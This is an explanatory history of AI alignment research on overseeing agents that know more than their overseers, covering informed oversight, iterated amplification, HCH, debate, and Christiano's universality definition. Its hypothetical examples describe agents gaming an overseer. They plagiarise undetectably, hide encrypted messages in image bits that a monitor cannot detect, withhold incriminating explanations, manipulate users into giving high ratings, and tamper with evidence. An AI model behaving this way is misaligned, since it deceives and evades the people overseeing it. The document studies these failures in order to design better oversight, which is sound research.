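# From informed oversight to eliciting latent knowledge, 2016 to 2021

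## Training an AI on an overseer's judgment

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of how to train an AI to tell its trainers things that it has worked out and they do not know. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them want. The computer scientist Paul Christiano described an early form of the problem in 2016, under the name "informed oversight", and he and his collaborators restated it several times over the next five years. Every version involves an agent, which is an AI in training, and an overseer, which is the person or system whose evaluations of the agent's output are used to train it.

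### Why the verdict becomes the target

A modern AI model is a very large formula whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, developers choose a score, run the model on many examples, and use an algorithm called gradient descent to adjust the numbers in small steps that improve the score. In imitation learning, the score measures how closely the model's output matches what a human did in the same situation. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own output and receives a reward, which is a number rating that output.

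The rating used in training can come from a computer, which can score a game of Go, or from a person, who can label an image or tell good driving from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) discusses tasks that neither can rate well, such as designing a city's transit system. Nobody can say with much confidence which of two designs is better, and waiting ten years to find out would make training very slow.

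Christiano described the basic method in an interview for the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021). Developers show a person two attempts at a task and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict such choices, then train the agent to do whatever that model rates highly. The method depends on the person being able to tell which attempt is better.

Let T(y) be the real quality of an answer y, and let V(y) = T(y) + e(y) be the overseer's verdict, where e(y) is the overseer's error. Gradient descent has access only to V. When the overseer can check an answer, e is close to zero, and raising V raises T. When the overseer can't, an answer can score well because it is good or because the overseer misjudges it, and training reinforces both alike. Random errors average out over many examples, but systematic errors do not, and the overseer's error is systematic when it comes from not knowing a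 fact that the agent has learned. Christiano and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Their example is a system that maximises the satisfaction its users report and ends up manipulating them into giving high ratings.

The difficulty of overseeing an AI depends partly on when the overseer judges its work. Christiano gave Filan the example of an AI that writes a person's emails. The person can rate each email before it goes out, but an AI that has sent a hundred billion emails may be much better than the person at predicting which kind gets a reply. The person can instead wait for the reply and rate the whole exchange, or wait three years and rate the friendship. Waiting makes the work easier to judge, but it also gives the AI more opportunity to tamper with the evidence the person will use.

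A model trained to imitate a human gains nothing by departing from what the human did, so training doesn't push it to find errors in the overseer's judgment that favour it. But imitation also limits the model to the human's level and reproduces the human's mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer what the human really wanted and trains the model on that. Christiano doubted this approach because someone would have to decide which parts of human behaviour express values and which are limitations that people would gladly lose, and he thought no data separates the two cleanly.

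### Approval-directed agents and ALBA

In *Approval directed agents*, an essay for the website Arbital, Christiano noted that most thinking about AI safety had concerned machines that pursue goals. Such a machine predicts the consequences of each available action and picks the one whose consequences best fit its goal, so a small mistake in the goal can do great damage. An approval-directed agent instead estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking it over at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the overseer favours actions that lead to some result, the agent will work towards that result, but only as long as the overseer approves of the steps.

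Judging the agent's next action is easier for the overseer than judging outcomes, which would require the ability to evaluate the whole future to do properly. The overseer need only be somewhat smarter than the agent, and a human can manage that while the agent is weak. For stronger agents, Christiano proposed a scheme called ALBA in 2016. A human first trains a weak agent. Many copies of that agent, working together for longer than a single copy would, then form a more capable system that oversees the next agent. The two steps alternate, so the overseer and the agent become more capable together.

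DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero provided a working example of the pattern the following year. It has a network that suggests moves and a slow search that runs the network many times to find better ones. Training teaches the network to predict what the search will choose, and the improved network then makes the search stronger. Christiano drew the comparison in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). The comparison is imperfect in one respect, because the rules of Go determine who has won, and nothing comparable determines which transit system is best.

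### Iterated amplification, one cycle at a time

Iterated amplification is ALBA's successor, and Christiano and colleagues gave it an explicit algorithm. In it, a human expert H and several copies of an agent X form a composite system, Amplify^H(X), and X learns from this system instead of from H alone.

1. The training program draws a question Q, for instance whether a certain transit design would serve its city well. H puts a sub-question to X, such as what the design would cost, and receives an answer. After a fixed number of sub-questions H answers Q, and the program records every choice that H made along the way.
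2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict H's choices, which spares the human from taking part in every case.
3. H′ and X together answer many more questions and so produce a large stock of questions with answers.
4. X learns from this stock to give the final answer directly, with no sub-questions.

The cycle then repeats with the improved X (in practice all four processes run at once). At the start, X answers at random and H answers the easy questions alone. X learns to copy those answers, H can then use X's answers to work out slightly harder ones, and the difficulty rises as this repeats. Throughout training, the composite system stays slightly more capable than a single copy of X, so the target that X imitates improves as X does.

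The 2018 experiments replaced H with a hand-written procedure and gave X five puzzles. In one, X had to find where an item ends up after k applications of a fixed reshuffling σ of 64 items. Since σ^2k(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)), if X can handle eight applications, H can get the correct answer for sixteen by consulting X twice. X learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. The procedure had to handle between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per puzzle, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

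That shows the loop can be stable and need little computation. The experiments could not address whether people can break up real problems in this way, as the paper acknowledges, and OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) said the idea was in its very early stages. The puzzles also made the overseer's job easier, because H could ask for any basic fact about a puzzle and always got the correct answer. X therefore never had the chance to learn a fact that H could not get.

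### HCH

If the cycle ran forever and the imitation were perfect, X would give exactly the answers that Amplify^H(X) gives, so X = Amplify^H(X). Repeatedly substituting the right-hand side for the X inside it gives a human who consults humans who consult further humans, without end. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". If each person asks ten sub-questions, a tree with six levels below the top contains more than a million people (1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁶).

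Nobody could run such a tree, but HCH helps in thinking about where the training would lead. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, used it to turn two questions about amplification into questions about people. Amplification is safe in the limit of infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time if a vast tree of cooperating humans is safe. It is capable enough if such a tree can solve the problems we want advanced AI for. Hubinger saw a possible weakness here, because some hard problems may need flashes of insight that dividing the work can't reproduce.

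### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes helping a human judge by having two AIs argue against each other. Each AI answers a question, and then they take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing, and the game is zero-sum. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind.

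The judge hears one line of argument from an enormous tree of possible ones. If the debaters are strong, that line is evidence about the whole tree, much as a novice can tell which of two masters plays better by watching one game. This depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question.

Some mathematics supports their optimism. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice must also state the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty halvings only one number is left for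 the judge to test. More generally, if the judge is any algorithm with a modest (polynomial) running time, perfect debaters can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks the answers of one AI is limited to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

The proof assumes perfect play and a judge who can check the last step. The second assumption is the one relevant to hidden knowledge. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. In their one experiment, the debaters revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the debaters could not lie about what a pixel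 looked like.

### Why each overseer must know more than its agent

Amplification rests on an argument by induction. If an agent's overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows, the agent cannot score better by misleading the overseer than by helping, so the reward favours a helpful agent. Copies of that agent can then serve as trustworthy assistants and help the human oversee the next, stronger agent. A single failure undermines every later step, because a misleading agent goes on to advise the overseer of its successor. Christiano told Filan that people should be comfortable with this kind of training only when the human and the AI assistants are at least as smart as the AI they are about to train.

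The chain implies that the hardest thing the final AI can do breaks down into pieces that an unaided human can do. By 2021 Christiano thought of this as a rough upper limit on amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling, a related proposal in which AI assistants help people define rewards for increasingly hard tasks. He also had a simple counterexample to the idea that every task breaks down this way. The height of the Eiffel Tower cannot be worked out by answering easier questions, so somebody has to go and look. A model learns many such facts from its training data. A large enough team could in principle read the same data, but the trained model cannot replace that team, because it may know the tower's height without knowing how to find it out.

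Gradient descent can give an agent knowledge that neither the human nor any assistant has, so an overseer may reason better than its agent but still be less well informed. Informed oversight is the problem of closing this gap in knowledge.

The gap is less dangerous when the agent only imitates the amplified overseer, as X did in the puzzles, because an answer that draws on facts the overseer lacks counts as a bad copy. But Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use the amplified overseer to provide reward, and an agent that searches for reward will gain from anything its overseer misses.

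### Competitiveness, and outer and inner alignment

Developers could avoid the problem by forgoing whatever the agent knows and the overseer does not. Christiano rejected this because he wanted safe methods to be competitive, meaning they should need little more computation than the unsafe methods they replace. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which he endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the aim as AI assistants of any power that can compete with unaligned alternatives. His reason is economic. If an AI's advice makes a company more profitable but carries some risk of catastrophe that nobody understands, a cautious company will decline it and a rival will take it. Hubinger separates the resources needed for training from the usefulness of the finished system, and a method can fail on either count. An AI that never uses what its overseer does not know could need few resources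 to train and still lose to one that does.

Researchers also divide alignment itself into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns the reward. Hubinger tests for it by imagining a model that really tries to maximise the reward and asking whether we would like that model. Inner alignment concerns what training produces, since a model may earn a high reward throughout training while pursuing something else that happened to coincide with it. Christiano gives the example of a system that works well until, on one decision in a quadrillion, it starts trying to kill people.

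An overseer who rewards a false answer because she cannot tell that it is false has an outer alignment problem, and most of the work from informed oversight to ELK addresses problems of this kind. To separate them from inner alignment problems, Christiano often assumes that no single decision can do much harm. Bad behaviour in a new situation then matters little, because developers can feed it back into training, and the remaining difficulty is getting the reward right. He treats this as a way to pick a research problem, and he told Filan that he does not expect a final solution to divide neatly into outer and inner parts.

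### Timeline

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) lists Christiano as a co-author at UC Berkeley. He finished his doctorate in 2017 and worked at OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team. On 27 April 2021, he said in *Announcing the alignment research center* that he was now working full-time on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new non-profit. *ARC is hiring!*, the center's notice for early 2022, lists Christiano and Mark Xu as its research staff. Christiano was later head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He now heads ARC, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). In September 2026, he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit.

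| Date | Text or idea | Christiano's base |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | ALBA; informed oversight | UC Berkeley |
| October 2017 | *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* | OpenAI |
| May 2018 | Debate, by Irving and colleagues | OpenAI |
| October 2018 | Iterated amplification, by Christiano and colleagues | OpenAI |
| 2019 | Universality, a definition of being better informed; informed oversight in those terms | OpenAI |
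| 2020 | Inaccessible information; learning the prior, later called imitative generalisation | OpenAI |
| 2021 | Honest answers versus predicted human answers | ARC |
| December 2021 | Eliciting latent knowledge | ARC |

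## 2016: an overseer smarter than the agent can still know less

ALBA needs an overseer more capable than the agent being trained. In his February 2016 post *Adequate oversight*, Christiano asked when that advantage is enough for the overseer to give good rewards. An overseer that reasons ideally only needs to have all of the agent's information. But real reasoners miss most of what follows from their information. In *The informed oversight problem* (March 2016), Christiano framed the resulting difficulty as a problem that others could work on.

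### Two perfect reasoners

A perfect Bayesian assigns a probability to everything, updates correctly on each piece of evidence, and immediately sees whatever follows from what it knows. Suppose the agent A and the overseer B are both like this and start from the same probabilities. A chooses an output y with true value U(y), the quantity written T(y) above. A has evidence I_A, and B has evidence I_B, which includes all of I_A. B isn't certain of U(y), so it pays A its best estimate:

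B(y) = E[U(y) | I_B]

A doesn't know what B will estimate, so it picks the y with the highest reward it can expect:

E[B(y) | I_A] = E[ E[U(y) | I_B] | I_A ] = E[U(y) | I_A]

The last step uses the law of iterated expectations. If a patient thinks a treatment has a 70% chance of working, and her doctor knows everything she knows and more, she should expect the doctor's estimate to average 70%. It might be 90% or 20%, but if she expected it to be higher than hers on average, she should already have raised her own. So the output that A expects to earn the most is also the one A believes to be best. B still makes mistakes, but A can't exploit them because it can't predict their direction.

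The argument fails when A has evidence that B lacks. Suppose A can recommend either of two drugs and knows that one has a value of 0.9 and the other 0.1. B can't tell them apart and scores each at 0.5, so A has no reason to recommend the better drug. If the worse drug comes with a more convincing leaflet, A has a reason to recommend that one instead.

Giving B all of A's evidence would fix this for perfect Bayesians, but not for bounded reasoners, who can also differ in which logical facts they know. These facts follow from what a reasoner already knows but take work to find. Suppose A picks two 300-digit prime numbers, multiplies them and outputs the product. A knows the factors, but B may be unable to recover them, even with the same evidence and a much faster computer. B could do the same multiplication, but it doesn't know which primes A picked.

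Something similar can happen with any output that takes thought. A reaches y by a particular route and on the way comes across arguments about how good y is. B starts from y and, being smarter, can explore more routes than A could, but these may not include the one A took.

*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), an article for Arbital, pointed out that a weaker condition than perfect reasoning would be enough. B(y) has to be an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A can't predict whether B's score for any given y is too high or too low. A weak agent usually can't predict the errors in a strong overseer's estimates, except when the overseer is scoring the agent's own output. In one of the article's examples, A solves a Sudoku and outputs only part of the solution. B can easily solve the puzzle too, but the puzzle has many solutions and most of the ones B finds don't match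 A's fragment, so B can't tell whether the fragment belongs to a complete solution.

A can solve the Sudoku problem by showing the rest of its solution for B to check, but another of the article's examples has no such remedy. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a version in which A draws pictures of cats and B has to make sure that A isn't hiding messages in them. The lowest-order bits of each picture should be random, but A can replace them with a message encrypted with a third party's public key. B can't tell the encrypted message from random bits without the private key.

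A commenter on Arbital's *Informed oversight* distinguished the two cases by whether a good output has a short proof that it is good. A correct Sudoku fragment has one, but a clean picture doesn't. A tainted picture has a short proof that it is tainted, but A holds it. Realistic outputs will have many arguments for and against them, so the commenter asked how an overseer could get the agent to produce the arguments against. Two years later, the debate proposal had a second AI produce them.

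### The game with A, B and U

*The informed oversight problem* sets this up as a game. A receives an input x and produces an output y. B looks at both and returns a score B(x, y), which becomes A's reward. A training procedure then searches for a version of A that scores well. The task is to modify the game so that A maximises the true value U(x, y) as well as it can.

The game's assumptions favour the overseer. B is more capable than A, wants U to be high, and scores A accordingly. Training works, so A becomes good at earning reward. B lacks only a guarantee that it can understand A's internal workings.

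Christiano's main example is an agent, A, that is supposed to produce original work. A can easily reword an obscure book, and anyone who compared the two texts would notice. But the overseer, B, doesn't know which book to check and can't read them all, so it scores the copy as highly as it would score original work.

Taylor and colleagues distinguished this from scalable oversight, the problem of training an AI when human feedback is expensive, which Amodei and colleagues described the same year. In the plagiarism case, more feedback of the same kind wouldn't help, because B could read the copied book repeatedly without learning where it came from.

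### Counting queries to an oracle

Christiano also gave a toy model that measures thinking by the number of queries made to an oracle. The oracle O turns any string of bits into another string that looks random, and the only way to learn its answer for a given string is to query it. A smarter agent is one that can make more queries. The cheating output is O(zxx), the oracle's answer to a secret string z followed by two copies of the input x.

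A version with specific sizes shows how lopsided the contest is. In it, x has 20 bits and z has 160. A has to find a string w for which O(xw) begins with 20 zeros and attach 200 random bits, which correspond to the low-order bits of the cat picture. The output is worth 1 if A does both and −1 if the attached bits are instead O(zxx) for some z.

1. An honest A tries one w after another. Each has a chance of 1 in 2^20 of working, so A needs about a million queries (2^20 = 1,048,576). It then flips 200 coins.
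2. A cheating A does the same search, picks a z and attaches O(zxx) in place of the coin flips. This costs one extra query.
3. B can check w with a single query. To expose the cheat it has to find z, and there are 2^160 possibilities, or about 1.5 × 10^48.

Suppose B can make roughly 2^40 queries, a million times as many as A. B's chance of finding z is 1 in 2^120, so it has to give both outputs the same score, although A could prove its own guilt with one query by naming z.

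This reward neither encourages nor discourages cheating, so A will cheat if doing so brings even a small advantage. In the plagiarism example, the advantage is that copying a good book is easier than writing one. The model shows that no way of scoring x and y alone can work in every case unless B's lead over A is astronomical. It doesn't show that ordinary tasks are this hard, since the books in a library aren't encrypted and a clever overseer may find ways to narrow the search.

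B could also look at how A arrived at its output. A log of A's queries would contain zxx, which is all B needs. According to jessicat, this would let B use all of A's information, but B would have to understand something about A's mental architecture, and a solution that assumed less would be better. How much B has to understand depends on A's design. B can see which books A consulted if A looks them up in an external memory, but no log records a book that A memorised during training, because it is spread across the network's weights.

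*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, a post written in response to Christiano's, tried to do without such access. A picks arbitrarily among the outputs that B scores well, and some of those may be bad, so the post proposed changing the objective until only one policy is best. A now chooses a probability distribution d over outputs, and its objective is

E_d[B(y)] − β · KL(d ‖ q)

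where q is a reference distribution, KL measures how far d departs from q, and β sets how much that matters. The best d gives each y a probability proportional to q(y) · exp(B(y)/β). If q is uniform, A has to spread its outputs evenly over everything that B rates equally highly. In the oracle game this favours honesty, because 200 coin flips contain 200 bits of randomness and O(zxx) contains at most the 160 bits of z.

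Christiano replied that the problem would return when someone tried to measure the randomness during training. One way is to train a second model to estimate how likely A is to produce each string. But that model can't distinguish O(zxx) from coin flips any better than B can, so it would give the cheat full credit. The proposer suggested building A to report its own probabilities, then agreed that this wouldn't work for the oracle example.

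Christiano also doubted that the best solution to the new objective would always be a good one. Flawed plans can outnumber sound ones, because a plan with a subtle bug in one step can vary freely in the others, while a sound plan may have to get every step right. If B gives the same score to ten sound plans and a thousand flawed ones, an agent that picks among them uniformly at random will choose a flawed plan about 99% of the time.

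### Paying the agent to explain itself

A can reveal its own cheating with little effort, so B might reward it for doing so. Christiano suggested having A output a report along with its work. For a story, the report could list the books the story draws on. Taylor and colleagues thought it would be hard to decide what form a report should take in general, because a format that reveals plagiarism may not reveal hidden messages or a kind of cheating nobody has thought of.

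Suppose a suitable format exists, and B can measure how much it learned from the report, Info. The obvious reward is B + λ·Info, where the first term is B's score for the work after reading the report and λ is the weight given to information. The scores below are invented.

| What A does | B | Info | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes original work | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
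| Writes derivative work and lists its sources | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Writes derivative work and withholds its sources | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

B wants A to produce original work. Original work scores 0.8 + 0.1λ, which beats the 0.9 for derivative work with the sources withheld only if λ is greater than 1. It beats the 0.3 + 0.9λ for derivative work with the sources listed only if λ is less than 0.625. No value of λ meets both conditions, so A always produces derivative work. It withholds the sources when λ is below two-thirds and lists them when λ is above two-thirds.

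The same failure occurs with an agent that always copies but lists its sources only one time in nine. Its average Info is 0.1, the same as for original work, but its average B is higher, at 0.83. It therefore earns more than the original writer, whatever weight Info is given.

The result depends on the scores. If original work scored 0.85 instead of 0.8, any λ between 0.5 and about 0.69 would give it the highest reward. But to find that range, B would need to know how good undetected plagiarism looks, and B can't recognise undetected plagiarism. Raising λ to be safe makes things worse, because A chooses the work as well as the report. The commenter at Arbital noted that an agent rewarded in this way will choose actions that are rich in information. If A gets more reward for confessing, it will plagiarise so that it has something to confess.

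### Saunders's proposals

William Saunders made two attempts at the problem and designed an experiment. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders (2017) changed the reward so that the agent no longer loses reward by explaining its work. B scores each piece of work before reading its explanation, but using every earlier explanation. B rewards information only when it is new.

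With the invented scores and λ = 1, the first plagiarised story with its sources listed earns 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, twice what A would get for withholding them. The next time A plagiarises in the same way, B recognises it and gives 0.3, with nothing for the explanation. Original work still gets 0.8, so A switches to it. A gains nothing by saving explanations for later, because each piece of work is a separate episode and A maximises only the reward for the current one.

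The scheme in effect rewards each kind of cheating once in order to learn about it. This works if an explanation helps B recognise other cases of the same kind, but Saunders acknowledged that it doesn't help with deception that A can't explain in a general way. The oracle game is an example, since learning one z gives B no information about the next. He also expected explanations to be hard to train, because each type is rewarded only once. A may also learn a deceptive trick some time before it can explain it, and B would have no way to notice in the meantime.

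His other proposal, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, is to make the punishment large enough to compensate for how rarely B will catch A. Saunders took the principle from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain. B draws a random piece of advice, such as the title of a book to compare with A's work. If B finds a forbidden action using the advice, A receives a penalty inversely proportional to the probability of drawing that advice.

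Suppose the library has 1,000 books, A copies one of them, and the copy would normally score 1. B checks one book at random and applies a penalty of 1,000 if it is the one A copied. A's expected reward is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.001, which is less than the zero it would get for writing nothing. The same calculation applies to the oracle game, where the advice is a random 160-bit string and the penalty is 2^160.

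Saunders made two assumptions explicit. The set of possible advice must always contain something that would expose the cheat, and A must correctly understand how B calculates the reward. The first is hard to meet for offences nobody has foreseen. B could draw advice from all strings up to some length, since one of them presumably describes what A did wrong, but some of those strings might persuade B that a harmless action was forbidden.

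The second assumption drew the main objection in the discussion of *Improbable Oversight*. If useful advice turns up less than once in a billion draws, A will never receive the penalty in training and will turn out as if the penalty didn't exist. An agent needs about Var(R)/ε² examples to learn the average of its reward R to within ε. A penalty of 1/p that arrives with probability p has a variance of about 1/p, so learning the average to within 0.5 takes roughly 4/p examples. That is 4,000 examples for the library, four billion for advice that comes up once in a billion draws, and about 6 × 10^48 for the oracle game.

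The defence was that a sufficiently intelligent A could work out the expected penalty without ever receiving it. The objector replied that a reinforcement learner gets its aims from training, so the penalties have to appear there somehow. B could show A made-up examples of plagiarism with the right negative rewards. That would teach A to avoid those kinds of plagiarism but leave it uncertain about any kind B hadn't thought of. The objector granted that a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching plagiarism is somewhat easier to arrange than a 90% chance.

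An honest A would also be affected, because if it hasn't read the whole library, it might write something that happens to resemble a book in it. In Saunders's example, A chooses between writing an essay on Shakespeare and one on an obscure blog post. Many more books discuss Shakespeare, so A would write about the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay were worth more. A would also favor actions whose faults, if they had any, would be the hardest to find. Saunders could correct for this if B knew the exact probability of detection, but he called that unrealistic and suggested using a lower bound instead.

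These arguments all rest on imagined agents, but Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* described an experiment that could produce the problem in a small neural network. The agent has to alter some data as little as possible while removing all trace of a sensitive variable. The overseer sees the altered data, along with the sensitive values for half of the cases, and rewards the agent when it fails to predict the other values. The agent's second objective is to keep the sensitive information in a form that its own decoding network can read. Saunders expected the agent to find a code that its decoder could read but the overseer couldn't. The agent could then give the overseer a copy of the decoder as an explanation, and choose how honest to be by adding more or less noise to that copy.

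### Whether every approach needs a solution

Christiano argued that any approach to making advanced AI safe may have to solve informed oversight. This is plausible because the game gives the overseer an advantage that people will eventually lack, when they have to oversee systems that know more than they do and may reason better. If even a smarter overseer can't get a weaker agent to do its best, people will be in a worse position. The difficulty can also arise outside ALBA, whenever developers select an AI by how good its work appears.

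Imitation is the main way around this, but Taylor and colleagues doubted that it would work for hard tasks. To imitate an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer. Learning that model could be much harder than learning to design engines, which would make imitation uncompetitive.

In the oracle model, B cannot solve the problem if it sees only x and y. This is a serious difficulty if the problem is unavoidable, as Christiano argues. A solution may still be possible if B can also learn something about how A arrived at y. Christiano's argument that the problem must be solved is therefore also an argument for finding out what goes on inside the agent, which the 2016 game had left open.

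Christiano later added a note to the post saying that by the end of 2016 he no longer saw the problem as the most serious one. He returned to it in 2019 with a new account of what the overseer has to know.

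## 2019: universality as a definition of being better informed

Amplification and debate rely on humans being able, with help, to follow any reasoning an AI might do, but some effective reasoning may be beyond even a very large team. In *Towards formalizing universality* (January 2019), Christiano tried to define what an overseer would need for this never to be a problem. The overseer is a question-answering system A, such as an HCH tree or a debate. A is universal if it is better informed than every simple enough computation C, where C could be a chess program or the entire process of training a neural network. Christiano called this property "ascription universality", a deliberately awkward name meant to mark the definition as preliminary and leave better names free for better definitions.

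### Reading beliefs into a system

Christiano finds out what A believes by asking it. If A answers "probably" when someone asks whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two), then A believes there probably are. The questions and answers are in a fixed language L, such as English with terms of any length. This method would miss the beliefs of someone who speaks only Spanish or who lies, but that only makes the test harder for A to pass, because A gets no credit for knowledge it doesn't state. The strictness is reasonable because an overseer's knowledge is useful only if people can access it.

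C may not answer questions at all, or may not answer them honestly. Christiano gave several ways of reading beliefs into it:

- Put questions to C in some code and take its answers as its beliefs, or work out which beliefs about hidden facts would explain those answers.
- Assume that C is trying to achieve something and infer what it must believe. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves may imply that a pawn is worth three tempi, or three moves' worth of time.
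- Ask how C's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 had that number been composite, then the program knows that it is prime.
- Apply any of these methods to one part of C, or to C under particular conditions. A bilingual system that answers differently in Spanish and English has two sets of beliefs.

The prime number example requires someone to reason about what would happen if a prime weren't prime. Christiano wasn't sure that anyone could make this precise.

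He didn't expect people to run these procedures. He also didn't choose one as correct, because he doubted that even the question of what a human "really" believes has a single answer. A therefore has to compete with the beliefs that any reasonable method attributes to C. For example, someone can treat a chess program as trying to win and infer its beliefs about the rules, or treat it as imitating a human and infer its beliefs about people. A has to do at least as well as both sets of beliefs.

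The definition is least formal about what counts as "reasonable". Christiano's guideline is that the method must not do the difficult reasoning itself. A program that prints "yes" in reply to everything will print "yes" when asked whether Fermat's last theorem is true, but anyone who interprets this as the program knowing the theorem has supplied the mathematics themselves.

### The dominance condition

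A better-informed reasoner can be less accurate on some questions. Suppose a die has landed on 2. Someone who knows nothing about the roll gives 6 a probability of 1/6, while someone who knows that the number is even gives it 1/3, which is further from the truth.

Christiano therefore compares two sets of beliefs from a viewpoint, which is a third set of beliefs. It could belong to the people deciding whether to trust the overseer. From the viewpoint 𝔼, the beliefs 𝔼¹ epistemically dominate the beliefs 𝔼² if the equation below holds for all bounded quantities X and all properties Φ that are "nice":

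𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

- X is any quantity whose value lies within fixed limits. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 or 0, and its expected value is the probability of "yes".
- 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² are infinite tables that give an estimate of every quantity. 𝔼¹[X] is the entry for X in 𝔼¹.
- 𝔼 is the viewpoint's own expectation. The viewpoint may not know what the tables contain, so it may have to estimate 𝔼¹[X] as well as X.
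- Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is a fact about the two tables, and the vertical bar means "given that".

The left side is the viewpoint's expectation of X after learning Φ. The right side is its expectation, also after learning Φ, of 𝔼¹'s estimate of X. If the two sides are always equal, the viewpoint defers to 𝔼¹ whatever it learns about either table.

Let X be 1 if a batch of vaccine is contaminated and 0 if it is clean. The viewpoint's estimate of X starts at 0.5. Conditioning on 𝔼¹[X] being about 0.9 and 𝔼²[X] being about 0.2 makes the right side of the equation about 0.9. If 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼², the viewpoint's estimate must also move to about 0.9, with no weight on the 0.2.

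Whether that is sensible depends on where the estimates came from. Suppose 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² also started at 0.5 and each ran a separate test. Their odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 4 multiply to 9 to 4, so the viewpoint should settle on about 0.69. 𝔼¹ doesn't dominate here, because 𝔼² has evidence that 𝔼¹ lacks. But if 𝔼¹'s 0.9 already takes the result of 𝔼²'s test into account, its other evidence must favour contamination by 36 to 1, and the viewpoint has no reason to move away from 0.9.

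The equation must hold for every Φ, so even if the viewpoint also learned that 𝔼² assigns probability 1 to a valve leak at the factory, its estimate would have to stay at 0.9. Christiano could therefore treat dominance as meaning that 𝔼¹ captures everything useful in 𝔼².

A "nice" Φ is simple to define and open in the product topology. Roughly, the second condition means that whenever Φ is true, a finite number of table entries, each known to limited precision, is enough to establish it. For example, "𝔼¹[X] is between 0.89 and 0.91" qualifies, but "𝔼¹[X] is exactly 0.9" doesn't. The restriction is there because X may concern 𝔼¹ itself. If X is 1 when 𝔼¹[X] is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, anyone who knows 𝔼¹'s exact estimate knows that it is wrong. Christiano thought that avoiding such paradoxes required at least this restriction, but he wasn't sure he had found exactly the right property.

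Dominance also depends on how a computation arrives at its beliefs. One program may carefully calculate an estimate, while another has the same number written into it as a guess. Their tables are identical, but someone reasoning from the given viewpoint may trust only the first.

### Matching the overseer to the computation

For any overseer A, someone can write a program C with more sophisticated beliefs, so no fixed A can dominate every C. Christiano therefore paired each C with an overseer A[C] of suitable size. He wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal Turing machine can run any other machine's program with only a modest slowdown.

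In the comments, Wei Dai asked how much simpler than A a computation has to be for A to dominate it. Christiano gave the example of max-HCH, a version of HCH that can search perfectly for the best answer. He hoped that max-HCH with a computing budget of kn would dominate max-HCH with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. If k were 3, overseeing a computation would take three times its budget, however large that budget was.

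In the idealised version of universality, A[C] depends only on how complex C is and can search perfectly. One of Christiano's candidates for A[C] uses HCH both to rate advice and to answer questions with it. Info(a, Q) rates how useful the advice a would be for answering the question Q. A perfect search finds the advice a* with the highest rating among texts about as long as a description of C, and Answer(Q, a*) gives the overseer's answer. Another candidate is a debate between perfect debaters, where the length of the debate depends on the complexity of C.

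In the practical version, the search is imperfect, so A[C] can also use C as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, the debaters could train alongside the network, share its weights and internal activity throughout, and refer to individual training examples. HCH could instead use interpretability tools, which are meant to show what a network is computing.

Christiano didn't expect the practical version of a procedure to be universal unless the idealised version was. He could therefore ask separately whether a procedure would work with perfect search, and whether shared weights or interpretability could make up for imperfect search. He concentrated on the first question. Even with perfect search, he worried that complicated inputs would make humans behave badly, so he imagined allowing each human only a small range of inputs. He thought none of the practical candidates would be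 universal without additional mechanisms.

A family of overseers A[·] is ascription universal, relative to a viewpoint 𝔼 and a language L, if for every computation C, the beliefs that A[C] states in L dominate, from 𝔼, the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C.

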